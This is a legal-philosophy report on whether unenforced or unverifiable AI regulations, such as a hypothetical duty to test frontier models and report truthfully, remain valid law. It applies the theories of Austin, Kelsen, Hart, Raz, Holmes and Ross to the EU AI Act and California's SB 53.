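# Whether AI rules that cannot be enforced are still law

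## The question, and the rules it is asked about

During the 2020s governments began to place legal duties on companies that build and use artificial intelligence. The European Union, California and New York City all have such laws in force. Some of the duties concern matters that only the company can easily see, such as what its own tests showed a new AI model could do, and regulators may lack the means or the will to check compliance. This revives the old question in the philosophy of law of whether a rule that nobody can enforce is still law. Earlier generations asked it mostly about statutes that had fallen out of use, whereas some AI duties may be unenforceable from the start.

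This report uses one simple duty, the testing rule, as its example: a developer must test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results truthfully. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. A dangerous capability might be expert help with making a biological weapon. No legislature has enacted the rule in quite these words, although one article of the EU's AI Act comes close. Suppose a legislature does enact it, by the correct procedure and with a fine for breach. Enforcement can then fail in four ways, which are lettered below for later reference.

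(A) The evidence exists, and the regulator has the power to demand records and impose fines, but it has too few staff to use either.

(B) The regulator could check compliance, but the official in charge publicly announces that it will not check or bring cases under the rule, perhaps because a new government dislikes the rule. The text of the rule does not change.

(C) No outsider can detect a false report. The developer's tests show that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon, but the developer reports that they showed no such help. Even a well-staffed regulator that fully intends to act cannot tell this report from an honest one.

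(D) Nobody can comply, because the rule requires a test that would reliably reveal the danger, and no such test exists. Any developer who releases a model breaks the rule, however careful they are.

Real regulators will rarely fit one case exactly. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, fits case A only to a degree, because a few dozen officials can do some enforcement but cannot look everywhere. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit with the new powers at 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported three days later that the office was adding 38. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

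The cases differ most in what would fix them. Case A needs money. Case B needs a change of mind or an election, and could be fixed overnight. Case C needs a technical means of checking compliance, or an insider who talks. Case D needs either new science or a legislature willing to redraft the rule. A rule in case A or B is *unenforced*, meaning that officials could apply it but do not, because they lack staff or choose not to. A rule in case C is *unverifiable*, meaning that nobody outside the regulated party can establish a breach. In case D, which fits neither term, everyone breaks the rule and the breach is no secret.

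### Valid, effective, legitimate

People who disagree about whether the testing rule is "still law" may be answering different questions. A rule has *validity* if it belongs to a legal system and so counts as law there. *Efficacy* is the degree to which people follow a rule, or officials apply it when someone breaks it. A whole legal system can also be more or less efficacious. A rule or an authority has *legitimacy* if its claim to obedience is justified, whatever its legal status.

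A speed limit that nobody polices shows how a rule's validity, efficacy and legitimacy can differ. Suppose a town council with the proper powers sets a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on a street and puts up signs, but there are no cameras or police patrols and most drivers do 50. The limit is valid because the council had the power to set it and used that power correctly. A driver who knocked down a child at 50 could not successfully argue that the street had no limit. The limit's efficacy is low because most drivers ignore it. Its legitimacy depends on other facts, such as where the street is and why the council chose it. The council has a good claim to obedience if the street runs past a school, and a much weaker one if it picked the street because a councillor lives there and likes quiet, though the limit is equally valid in both cases.

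On the next street, residents have put up a home-made sign, and everybody slows down. Their rule is effective, and very likely sensible, but it is not law. Efficacy also does not require police. If drivers on the first street kept to 30 out of habit, the limit would be effective without any fines, and the same could be true of a testing rule that developers followed because their engineers thought it right.

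These distinctions are standard, though not everyone draws them in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* treats the conditions of legal validity and the moral legitimacy of law as separate topics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Validity* ties validity to enforceability from its first sentence, describing valid law as what a ruler may impose by legal coercion. This test concerns what officials are entitled to do, and the rule on the unpoliced street passes it because an officer who turned up could write a ticket. The testing rule is unenforceable in the more practical sense that officials cannot or will not act even though they are entitled to. Theorists of law disagree about whether a rule can stay valid when its efficacy falls to nothing.

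### Why a model is harder to check than a document

California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The EU's nearest term is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission explains systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

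Some duties on the makers of these models are easy to check, at least in part. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Anyone can check online whether the summary has been published, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is accurate.

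Under the testing rule, that part is nearly the whole duty. What matters is what the model can do when someone pushes it hard. A model is a vast set of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can read its abilities off them. Testers have to find out by trying, and when an attempt fails, either the model lacks the ability or the tester went about it badly. The European Commission concedes on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made even a single decision.

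A group of experts convened by California's governor found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development, according to *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models* (Swift, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach California then took. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design the risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. The testing rule has the same structure, so how well it works depends on how well the claims are verified.

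Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to obtain a model for evaluation, along with documents, and to order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This access helps because its staff can in principle rerun a test and compare the result with the developer's. SB 53 contains no such power over the model. But even an official with full access examines the model as it is today, while the testing rule also concerns what the developer found and believed when it wrote the report. The developer's state of mind matters under both laws. In California a false statement about catastrophic risk is no violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In the EU, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) allows the Commission to fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently,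 including one that supplied misleading information. So a regulator in case C who somehow learned that a report was wrong would still have to determine what the developer believed and whether it had acted reasonably.

California's legislators noticed a related difficulty in determining who the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

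### The laws behind the example

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

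New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that employers use to screen candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

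The AI Act comes nearest to the testing rule. Under *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The wording partly avoids case D, because providers owe only the best testing currently available, which may be poor. It does assume that standardised protocols exist. Until a European standard is published, the article lets providers rely on a code of practice or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

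California avoided case D differently, by letting each large developer define its own thresholds and assessments and then holding it to them. As a result, no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer with an undemanding framework can comply in full.

### Postponed, repealed and voluntary rules

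Three sorts of rule look unenforceable and are not, because no binding duty is there to enforce.

Postponed rules are currently the most common kind in AI law. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until those dates, a company that ignores the requirements is not breaking the law.

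The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original wording, under which the duties applied "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines. The Commission is clear that providers had to comply during that year. Yet in September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Taken literally, the remark implies that the rules had previously existed only on paper. Both statements can be true if the Commission was describing the rules' validity and Regnier their efficacy.

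Repeal removes a rule from the law, but a vetoed bill was never law, so the question of whether it is still law does not arise. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required safety testing and yearly outside audits for the most powerful models. It passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill was closer to the testing rule than anything California has enacted since.

Voluntary commitments are not binding, though they often accompany duties that are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, is voluntary but helps providers meet binding duties. California's legislators drew this distinction in SB 53. They found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and that mandatory reporting was therefore necessary. If an unenforceable duty were not law, it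 would be hard to say what they added by making reporting mandatory.

### What turns on the answer

Officials and budgets change, so a developer that ignores the testing rule while it is unenforced needs to know whether it is incurring liability. If the rule stayed valid, a later prosecutor may be able to act on old breaches, within any time limit that applies; if it had lapsed, there was nothing to breach. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have used the period without enforcement to prepare. The answer also affects private parties. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and it protects employees in risk-related roles who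 disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation, a belief that would be hard to defend if the duty had ceased to be law. Under SB 813, another California statute, even a voluntary audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability when someone sues over AI harm, so a court might well consider the breach of a binding duty. Commercial contracts often include a promise to comply with applicable law, which could give a customer a claim against a developer that no regulator will pursue, and an insurer may ask about legal compliance before it sells a policy or pays on one. Firms that obey the rule also need to know whether it is still law. If a developer delays a release for months to test properly while a rival skips the tests and files a clean report, either the rival broke the law or the developer took an optional precaution.

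## What legal positivists say about rules that are not followed

Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted and how officials behave, and not on the law's merit. Rules that nobody follows are awkward for positivists because, if people make law by what they do, perhaps they can also unmake it by ignoring it. John Austin, Hans Kelsen, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz all thought that a rule remains law when someone breaks it. They disagreed about whether it remains law when people break it for decades without consequence, and their theories also differ on rules whose breach nobody could ever prove.

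### Austin and the empty threat

Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), defined a law as a kind of command. A command expresses a wish that someone do or refrain from something, and whoever gives it has the power and the intention to harm that person if they do not comply. Austin called the harm a *sanction* and held that people have a duty only if they are exposed to one. A command is a law when it covers a class of acts rather than one particular act. The testing rule fits this definition, because a legislature tells developers to test their models and threatens to fine them if they do not. Without the fine, it would be what the Roman jurists called an imperfect law. Austin classed such laws as advice, and his definition covers any statute that declares something a crime but sets no punishment.

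For Austin, a rule that people disobey can still be law. The philosopher William Paley had written that an obligation needs a "violent" motive. Austin replied that if this meant a motive certain to work, nobody could ever disobey a command, which is absurd. A heavier or likelier penalty makes people more likely to obey, but the command exists wherever there is "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil". On his view, the testing rule is plainly law in case A, where the regulator has too few staff but may still catch and punish a violation.

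Austin wrote that a speaker's wish is not a command if the speaker "cannot or will not" harm the listener, even if it is worded as one. A robber with an unloaded gun threatens the victim in the ordinary sense, but gives no command on Austin's definition, which requires real power as well as intention. By the same reasoning, a legislature whose penalty could never reach anybody would not be giving a command either.

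Cases B and C both come close to this. In case B the official in charge will not enforce the rule. But the legislature gave the command and has not withdrawn it, and the next official may act on this year's breaches. That possibility is enough for Austin, who required only a small chance of a sanction.

In case C the regulator cannot tell a false report from an honest one. The chance of being caught is still rarely zero in practice, because an engineer may talk or a lawsuit may bring out old emails. But if the chance were zero for a particular developer, Austin's definition would imply that this developer has no duty to report truthfully. A company whose staff gossip would have the duty and one that keeps its secrets perfectly would not, so a developer could escape the law by getting better at hiding breaches. One might avoid this by measuring the chance across all developers, since a law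 covers a class of acts, but Austin explained a person's duty by that person's own exposure to sanctions.

Austin is also somewhat inconsistent about how likely the sanction must be. He first described it as a harm that a disobedient person will "probably" suffer, and shortly afterwards said that the smallest chance is enough. The notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, an undergraduate course, treat rarely enforced statutes and states too weak to enforce their laws as a problem internal to Austin's theory. That seems right. A critic can raise the problem without a rival account of duty, because Austin himself made the prospect of harm essential but then required almost no chance of it.

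### Kelsen's separation of the penalty from its use

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen disagreed with Austin about what makes law binding. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he pointed out that a bandit may be able to take someone's money, but nobody has a duty to hand it over. In his view, a command is binding when a prior rule authorises the person who gives it, even if that person has no power to enforce it.

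Kelsen still thought that sanctions were essential to law, but he treated them as part of a rule's content. A law against theft provides that a judge ought to punish thieves. Whether judges do so is a matter of efficacy. If a thief escapes and the judge cannot punish him, the rule remains valid for both of them. In Kelsen's 1945 account, a rule meets the sanction requirement if it provides for a penalty, even if nobody can impose it.

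On this theory, a rule always gets its validity from another rule. A prison sentence is valid because a judge applied a statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature passed it as the constitution prescribes. The constitution may get its validity from an older one, but eventually the lawyer reaches a first constitution and has to presuppose that people ought to follow it. Kelsen called this presupposition the *basic norm*, a norm being a standard for how people ought to behave. He insisted that no fact could replace it, because nothing about how people ought to behave follows from how they do behave.

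He nevertheless gave efficacy a role, as a condition of validity but not the reason for it. *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an excerpt from the 1967 translation of his *Pure Theory of Law*, compares a legal system to a living person. People must be born and keep eating to live, but life is neither birth nor food. Similarly, a legal system needs lawmakers to create it and must remain broadly effective, but its validity is not the same thing as its creation or its effectiveness. After a successful revolution, the old constitution is no longer effective and all the rules under it lapse, even though nobody repealed them. If the new regime keeps some of the old statutes, these are strictly speaking new laws with old wording.

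In 1945 Kelsen accepted that a single rule can be valid while nobody obeys or applies it, provided that the legal system as a whole works. If this continues permanently, the rule loses its validity through desuetude, the lapse of a rule through long disuse. He reasoned that custom can end a rule because it can create one, and he thought that no legislature could prevent this by statute.

### What counts as following a rule

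Whether the testing rule could lapse in this way depends on what Kelsen meant by efficacy. His fullest account is in *General Theory of Norms*, published posthumously in 1979. *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms* (Burazin 2021) reconstructs that account and criticises parts of it. In this account, a rule is efficacious if people observe it or, when they do not, officials apply it. Motives are irrelevant, so a developer that tests its models only because it fears bad publicity still observes the testing rule. People and officials need only do these things "by and large".

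Burazin finds that a rule is efficacious in Kelsen's sense if everyone observes it, so that courts never have to act, if some people break it and courts punish most breaches, or if nobody observes it and courts punish most violators. Kelsen was not explicit about the most familiar situation, in which most people observe the rule and officials ignore those who do not. Burazin infers that he would have called such a rule inefficacious, because he made efficacy depend on what courts find and not on how many people observe the rule.

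On Burazin's reading of Kelsen, a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on an unpoliced street does not work even if nine drivers in ten keep to it out of habit, because nobody stops the tenth driver. This is an odd result, since most people would say that the limit works.

In his later work, Kelsen also took a broader view of what counts as applying a rule. A court applies a rule when it orders a penalty, and also when it finds no breach and acquits. The second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* had counted only penalties. On the later view, a regulator that regularly sues developers over false reports and loses does more for the rule's efficacy than one that never sues.

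### How a rule's validity begins and ends

A new rule cannot already be efficacious, because nobody can obey or apply it before it exists. Kelsen therefore required only the *possibility* of efficacy at the start. It must be possible for people to obey the rule and to break it, and for courts to apply it and to fail to. This has to be possible in general, and not in every single case. According to Burazin, a general rule then loses its validity in one of four ways:

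- Another rule repeals it.
- The legislature enacted it for a limited time, and the time runs out.
- It loses the possibility of being efficacious, for example because someone dissolves all the courts.
- It loses its efficacy, which is the case of desuetude.

Kelsen's late work distinguishes conditional from full validity. The testing rule is conditionally valid from the day a legislature enacts it, which means that it is law on the condition that people can obey or break it and courts can apply it or not. Suppose a court later finds that a developer released a model without testing it. According to Kelsen, the court then commands itself to order a fine against that developer, and the rule becomes fully valid for that case. If the court refuses to recognise the rule and nobody appeals, the rule never becomes fully valid for that developer, but it remains conditionally valid and another judge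 can apply it later.

Full validity differs from efficacy, because a court could issue the command to itself and then fail to carry it out. Burazin makes this point against Pablo Navarro, another commentator on Kelsen, who had treated the two as the same. The testing rule in cases A and B would remain conditionally valid for everyone but become fully valid for nobody, like a rule that has not yet had its first case, and it would still be law.

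Burazin accepts most of this but rejects the claim that disuse by itself ends a rule. In 1945 Kelsen had also described the principle as one that a national legal system may adopt. He did not show that any system had adopted it, nor why the basic norm should make each rule's validity depend on its own efficacy when the efficacy of the whole system would be enough. Burazin adds that a system that adopted the principle would undermine itself, because it would order officials to apply valid rules and also allow them to end any rule they disliked by not applying it. He concludes that a statute remains valid despite any amount of disuse, as long as it could still become efficacious and the rest of the system remains efficacious.

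This objection matters in case B, where an official who dislikes the testing rule might be able to repeal it by waiting. How serious the danger is depends on whether official inaction alone is enough to end a rule. Burazin reads Kelsen's definition of efficacy as implying that it is, whenever breaches occur. But Kelsen's example was a ban on selling alcohol that lapsed because the public resisted it and officials stopped applying it. If public resistance and official inaction are both necessary, a hostile official cannot end the testing rule while developers keep testing, and the objection is weaker. It still holds where the industry and the official both want the rule gone, which is plausible.

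### Rules that nobody can obey and rules that nobody can break

The requirement that efficacy be possible excludes rules that nobody can obey and rules that nobody can disobey. Kelsen's examples, as Burazin reports them, are "Human beings are to live forever" and "Human beings are to die". Kelsen thought that neither could be valid, because the point of a rule is to influence behaviour that might go either way. He had made a similar point about whole legal systems in 1945. A system that everyone always followed would amount to telling people to do whatever they do, and a system that everyone always contradicted would be just as meaningless.

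The testing rule in Case D demands a reliable test for dangerous capabilities. Nobody has invented one yet, but that does not make it impossible by the laws of nature, which is what Kelsen meant by a rule that nobody can obey. A developer can also avoid a breach by not releasing the model. For a company with a product to sell, that is hardly compliance in the usual sense, but it means that the rule works as a ban on release, which people can obey or break. If the rule also required tests of models already on the market, their developers could do nothing to comply. Kelsen's objection would then be much stronger, though he might still have said that the test was possible in principle.

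The opposite case, a rule that nobody can break, used to interest mainly philosophers. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) takes it up because software may come close to producing such rules. Günther compares a speed bump with a device that automatically keeps a car to the speed limit. A driver can still race over a speed bump and pay for the damage, but the device removes the driver's decision altogether. He also discusses the legal scholars Casey and Niblett's idea of directives that a computer would tailor to each person, such as a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday. If the car also followed such a directive automatically, the driver would have nothing left to judge or decide.

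Günther holds that people subject to a norm must have "the actual freedom to behave in a manner that deviates" from it. Kelsen's reason was logical, that an "ought" is empty if it can never differ from what happens, whereas Günther is worried about responsibility. People who cannot deviate no longer need to understand a rule or find a motive for keeping it, and he fears that they would lose the ability to judge rules and criticise bad ones. He does not say that an automated speed limit stops being law, and he treats the use of such devices as a matter of degree.

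Kelsen's limit would rarely apply to anything engineers could build. If chip makers designed hardware that would not run a new model until a regulator had recorded its test results, somebody could still break the testing rule by tampering with the hardware or giving the regulator false results. Günther's worry would arise much earlier, when the developer's staff saw that the hardware had let the model run and so stopped asking themselves whether it was dangerous.

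### Hart and Raz on the system and the single rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that law rests on a social practice. Officials in any legal system share tests for deciding which rules count as law, such as enactment by a legislature or a precedent from a higher court. Calling a rule valid means saying that it passes these tests. Hart called the shared practice the *rule of recognition*. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he compares it to the scoring rule of a game, which players and umpires use constantly but seldom state. He rejected Austin's picture of law as orders backed by threats, and he disliked talk of a presupposed foundation like Kelsen's basic norm.

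H.L.A. Hart illustrates legal validity with a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the council the power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power. The statute is valid because in England whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Nobody can show that this last rule is valid, just as nobody can check whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long, but anyone can observe that English officials use it. None of these steps depends on whether people in Oxfordshire obey the by-law.

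Hart found "no necessary connection" between the validity of a particular rule and its efficacy, meaning that the rule is obeyed more often than not. Unlike Kelsen's measure of efficacy, Hart's depends on obedience and not on what courts do about breaches. He allowed one exception, which is that a country's tests for what counts as law may include what he called a rule of obsolescence, under which a rule is no longer law if it has long ceased to be efficacious. Whether a country has such a rule depends on what its officials do. For Kelsen, desuetude can end a rule in any legal system, whatever the legislature says, whereas for Hart it does so only in systems that recognise it.

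A legal system as a whole does have to be effective. If people disregard all its rules for long enough, it is no longer the legal system of that society, and it becomes pointless to discuss who has which rights under it. Such statements would still be meaningful, though. A good way to teach Roman law is to talk as if it were still in force, and Hart mentions a White Russian exile who still claims property under the Tsars' inheritance rules.

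Hart also argued against the theory, often associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that calling a rule valid means predicting that courts will enforce it. A judge who calls a rule valid is giving part of the reason for her decision, not forecasting it. The lawyer for a developer in case B might tell her client that the company is breaking the law but that nobody will fine it this year. She would not contradict herself, because only the remark about the fine is a prediction.

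Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, examined why a legal system must be effective as a whole but each of its rules need not be. In *The Concept of a Legal System* (1970) he accepted that a legal system exists only if it is generally effective, but he doubted that counting breaches could establish this. Nobody can sensibly say how many times a person obeyed the law against murder yesterday, and breaches differ in importance, since a successful coup damages a legal system more than any number of parking offences. In *The Authority of Law* (1979) he described a legal system as a set of rules that courts and similar bodies have a duty to apply. Efficacy helps to settle which system is in force in a country, for instance when two governments both claim to rule it. Within that system, a rule counts as law if the courts have to apply it when a case comes before them.

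The EU's AI Act belongs to the legal order of the EU, and the duties in California's SB 53 belong to the law of California. Both of these systems work, so none of these positivists would say that AI rules would all stop being law if regulators could enforce none of them. An unenforced AI rule remains valid partly because people in the same place obey and use the rest of the law, for example by paying their taxes and taking their contract disputes to court.

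### The four cases compared

None of the four authors discussed AI, so the table's entries are inferences from their theories. The four authors also disagreed about much besides efficacy.

| Case | Austin | Kelsen | Hart | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: too few staff | Law, since a small chance of a fine is enough | Law, unless breaches go unpunished for so long that disuse ends the rule | Law, unless the country has a rule of obsolescence and the disuse has lasted long enough | Law, since courts would have to apply it if a case came |
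| B: an official announces that there will be no enforcement | Law, as long as a later official might act | Law at first, but at risk if the refusal becomes permanent and developers stop complying | Law, because an announcement is not a repeal, though a rule of obsolescence could end it later | Law, since courts would have to apply it if a later official sued |
| C: no outsider can detect a false report | Law if there is any chance of exposure, otherwise only advice | Unclear, because it depends on what makes applying a rule "possible" | Law, because the tests for validity do not normally include detection | Law, since courts would have to apply it if proof ever appeared |
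| D: the required test does not exist | Law, since a developer that releases a model risks a fine | Law if a developer can comply by not releasing | Law, unless the country's tests exclude impossible demands | Law, unless the courts have a duty to disregard impossible demands |

For cases A and B the differences are small, at least in the early years. None of the theorists in the table would say that the testing rule had stopped being law six months after an official promised not to enforce it. Kelsen's answers depend on how much time has passed, and so do Hart's in a country with a rule of obsolescence.

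Legal positivists disagree less about Case D than one might expect, mainly because a developer can always choose not to release a model. Someone who thinks an impossible demand cannot be law will probably need a different theory, such as the American jurist Lon Fuller's. Case C is harder, especially for Kelsen's theory.

### A breach that no court can find

In case C, developers can follow the testing rule by reporting truthfully and break it by lying. The courts are open and can impose fines, so only proof is missing. This matters a great deal under Kelsen's late formulation, in which a rule directs a court to order a certain penalty *if the court finds* that someone has done a certain thing. The penalty depends on that finding, not on the breach itself. A court that never makes the finding therefore never neglects its duty, even though no one is ever penalized.

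Courts can easily apply the testing rule's duty to file a report, because anyone can see when one is missing. The problem arises with the duty to report truthfully.

Whether that duty could be valid depends first on whether courts could possibly apply it. If "possible" means that no law of nature prevents it, they could, because an insider could produce the original test results tomorrow. This is the most natural reading of Kelsen, given his examples about living forever and dying. But Burazin also discusses a country without courts, where a rule could not be valid because nobody could apply it. No law of nature prevents a country from setting up courts, so if their absence counts, "possible" must mean something more practical. A court that could never obtain evidence would then be rather like no court at all, and the duty to report truthfully would never have been law, even though honest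 developers were observing it. In Kelsen's late theory, duties of ordinary behaviour exist only because the rules about penalties imply them, so the duty would be invalid along with the fine.

Even if the rule passes this test and is valid at the start, it could lapse later for lack of efficacy. Kelsen made an exception for rules that courts never apply because nobody breaches them, such as a ban on something that people could do but never do, and counted these as efficacious. So the testing rule is efficacious if every developer reports truthfully, but not if some lie and nobody catches them. On Burazin's reading, efficacy depends on whether courts act on most of the breaches that occur, however few there are, so even one undetected lie every few years would leave the rule inefficacious.

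Outsiders cannot tell these two situations apart, since both produce regular reassuring reports and no court cases. If the rule's validity depended on which situation was real, only the liars could know whether it was still law. That is a good reason to reject either Kelsen's claim about disuse or Burazin's reading of efficacy, though it does not show which one is wrong.

In earlier work, from 1945, Kelsen wrote that people create a custom only if they regard what they do as conforming to some binding norm, and not as a matter of arbitrary choice. He also held that desuetude, the lapse of a law through long disuse, is a custom. A developer that falsifies its test results and hides the originals does not think it is following a norm. On this view, secret lying could go on for a century without becoming a custom, and the duty to report truthfully would survive.

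Hart and Raz can reply that case C is a problem about evidence, not law. Suppose a developer files a false report and its emails reveal the lie ten years later, before the time limit for bringing a case has run out. The judge will ask whether the legislature properly enacted the testing rule and whether anyone had repealed it, not whether an outsider could have discovered the lie at the time. Kelsen could also accept this result, because the emails show that a court was able to apply the rule after all. His late theory casts doubt on the rule's legal status only in cases where proof never appears, and those cases never reach a judge.

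Two disagreements remain. One is about long disuse, which Kelsen thinks can end a rule in any country and Hart thinks can do so only in some. Court decisions can help settle this, because it is difficult to reconcile Kelsen's claim with a country whose judges knowingly apply a statute after a century of neglect.

The other is about a duty that no court could ever apply, so court decisions are no help. Kelsen saw law as a technique for organising force, and someone who agrees may well think that a fine that nobody can ever receive adds nothing to a moral appeal for honesty. For Hart and Raz, the statute itself settles the matter. An employee who is drafting the report and knows that nobody will ever check it can still look up the law and find that it requires the truth.

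## Theories that make enforcement, fairness or feasibility part of law

The company that employs the person drafting the report may instead ask its lawyer what will happen if the report is false. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, treated the answer to such a question as the law itself in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He said that clients pay lawyers to predict when the courts will turn the power of the state against them. Anyone who wants to know the law "and nothing else", he argued, should look at it as a bad man would, who has no conscience but wants to keep his money and stay out of prison. Holmes called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting something.

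Holmes accepted some odd consequences of his theory. On his view, the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that whoever breaks it will pay damages, and the bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act. Holmes could think of just two further disadvantages that the law attaches to prohibited acts, and he thought both minor. One is that a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, which might trouble a developer that had promised to deliver an untested model to a customer by a certain date.

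A lawyer who took Holmes literally would forecast a small chance of a fine in case A, where the regulator has too few staff. In case B, where an official has promised not to enforce the rule, she would forecast no fine this year and perhaps one after an election. In case C, where no outsider can detect a false report, she would forecast no fine for filing one. On this reading, the developer has a duty to file a report, because a missing one is easy to prove, but no duty to file a true one.

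Holmes came close to drawing this conclusion. He had heard the naturalist Louis Agassiz say that a German population would rise up if a glass of beer cost two cents more, and he thought a statute that provoked such a rising would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. The lying developer would defeat a statute in secret rather than by open revolt, but in both cases the bad man would predict that it would not be enforced.

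Holmes's theory gives the opposite result in Case D, where the required test does not exist. Every developer that releases a model breaks the rule, and the violation is easy to see, so a willing regulator can fine them all. For Holmes, the impossible rule is therefore law, and it works as a tax on releasing models.

Holmes may not have meant all this. He presented the bad man as a device for studying law, asked his listeners to be indifferent to greater things only "for the moment", and called the law a deposit of our moral life. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban 1997) argues that his taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. On a milder reading, Holmes was describing what clients buy from lawyers. The lawyer in case C would then have given a correct forecast, but her client may still have a duty that she did not mention.

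### What Ross predicted

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross worked out a more careful version in *On Law and Justice*, published in Danish in 1953 and in English in 1958. *This cannot be its meaning in the mouth of the judge* (Holtermann, 2015) quotes his definition. Ross's example is section 28 of the Danish Bill of Exchange Act, which requires whoever accepts a bill to pay it on the due date. For Ross, to call this section valid Danish law is to predict that it will be an integral part of a court's reasons if someone brings a case, the court considers that the facts named in the section exist, and the relevant circumstances have not changed in the meantime.

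These conditions matter in case C. Ross was predicting what a court would do with a case brought before it, not whether anyone would catch the person who fails to pay. If a case about a false report under the testing rule reached a court, and the judge believed the report to be false, she would surely cite the rule. So for Ross the duty to report truthfully is valid law even if no such case ever arises, whereas Holmes's bad man would say there is no duty.

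Case C is difficult for Ross in particular because he wanted statements about valid law to count as empirical science and accepted verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has factual content only if some experience could test it. On his blog, Leiter Reports (2022), the philosopher Brian Leiter names this doctrine as one of two commitments that cause serious problems for Ross's theory. A prediction about lawsuits over false reports is hard to test if there are never any lawsuits. Ross could answer that his definition depends on what the court *considers* to be the facts, so a judge who wrongly punished an honest developer would also confirm the prediction. This answer rescues the theory, but it has the strange result that the best available evidence that a rule against lying is law would be a miscarriage of justice.

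### Hart's objection to prediction

Hart made the same objection to Ross as to Holmes, that a judge who calls a rule valid is not forecasting her own decision. In a 1959 review of Ross's book, he wrote that the predictive definition of validity "cannot be its meaning in the mouth of a judge". In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he accepted that a spectator may well treat a rule as a sign that judges will probably punish people who break it. But a judge who consulted the rule only to learn what she was likely to do would have no basis for deciding.

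Holtermann thinks Hart attacked a view Ross never held. Ross was proposing what legal scholars *should* mean by "valid law" if they want to practise a science, and he did not claim to describe how judges talk. Danish uses *gældende* for a rule that is in force, as a scholar might report, and *gyldig* for a rule that a judge regards as binding, but the 1958 translation rendered both as "valid". On Holtermann's reading, scholars can predict that Danish courts will use section 28 because Danish judges think it binding, although Ross believed the judges were mistaken.

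This is a good defence of Ross, but it limits what his theory can settle. If the scholar's prediction depends on judges regarding the testing rule as binding, the judges must have some basis for that view other than the prediction. They would presumably check whether the legislature enacted the rule, as Hart said they should.

One of Hart's examples matches case C almost exactly. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he imagined a man who has a duty to report for military service but has no chance of being caught because he has fled the country or bribed the police. Hart saw no contradiction in saying that this man still has the duty.

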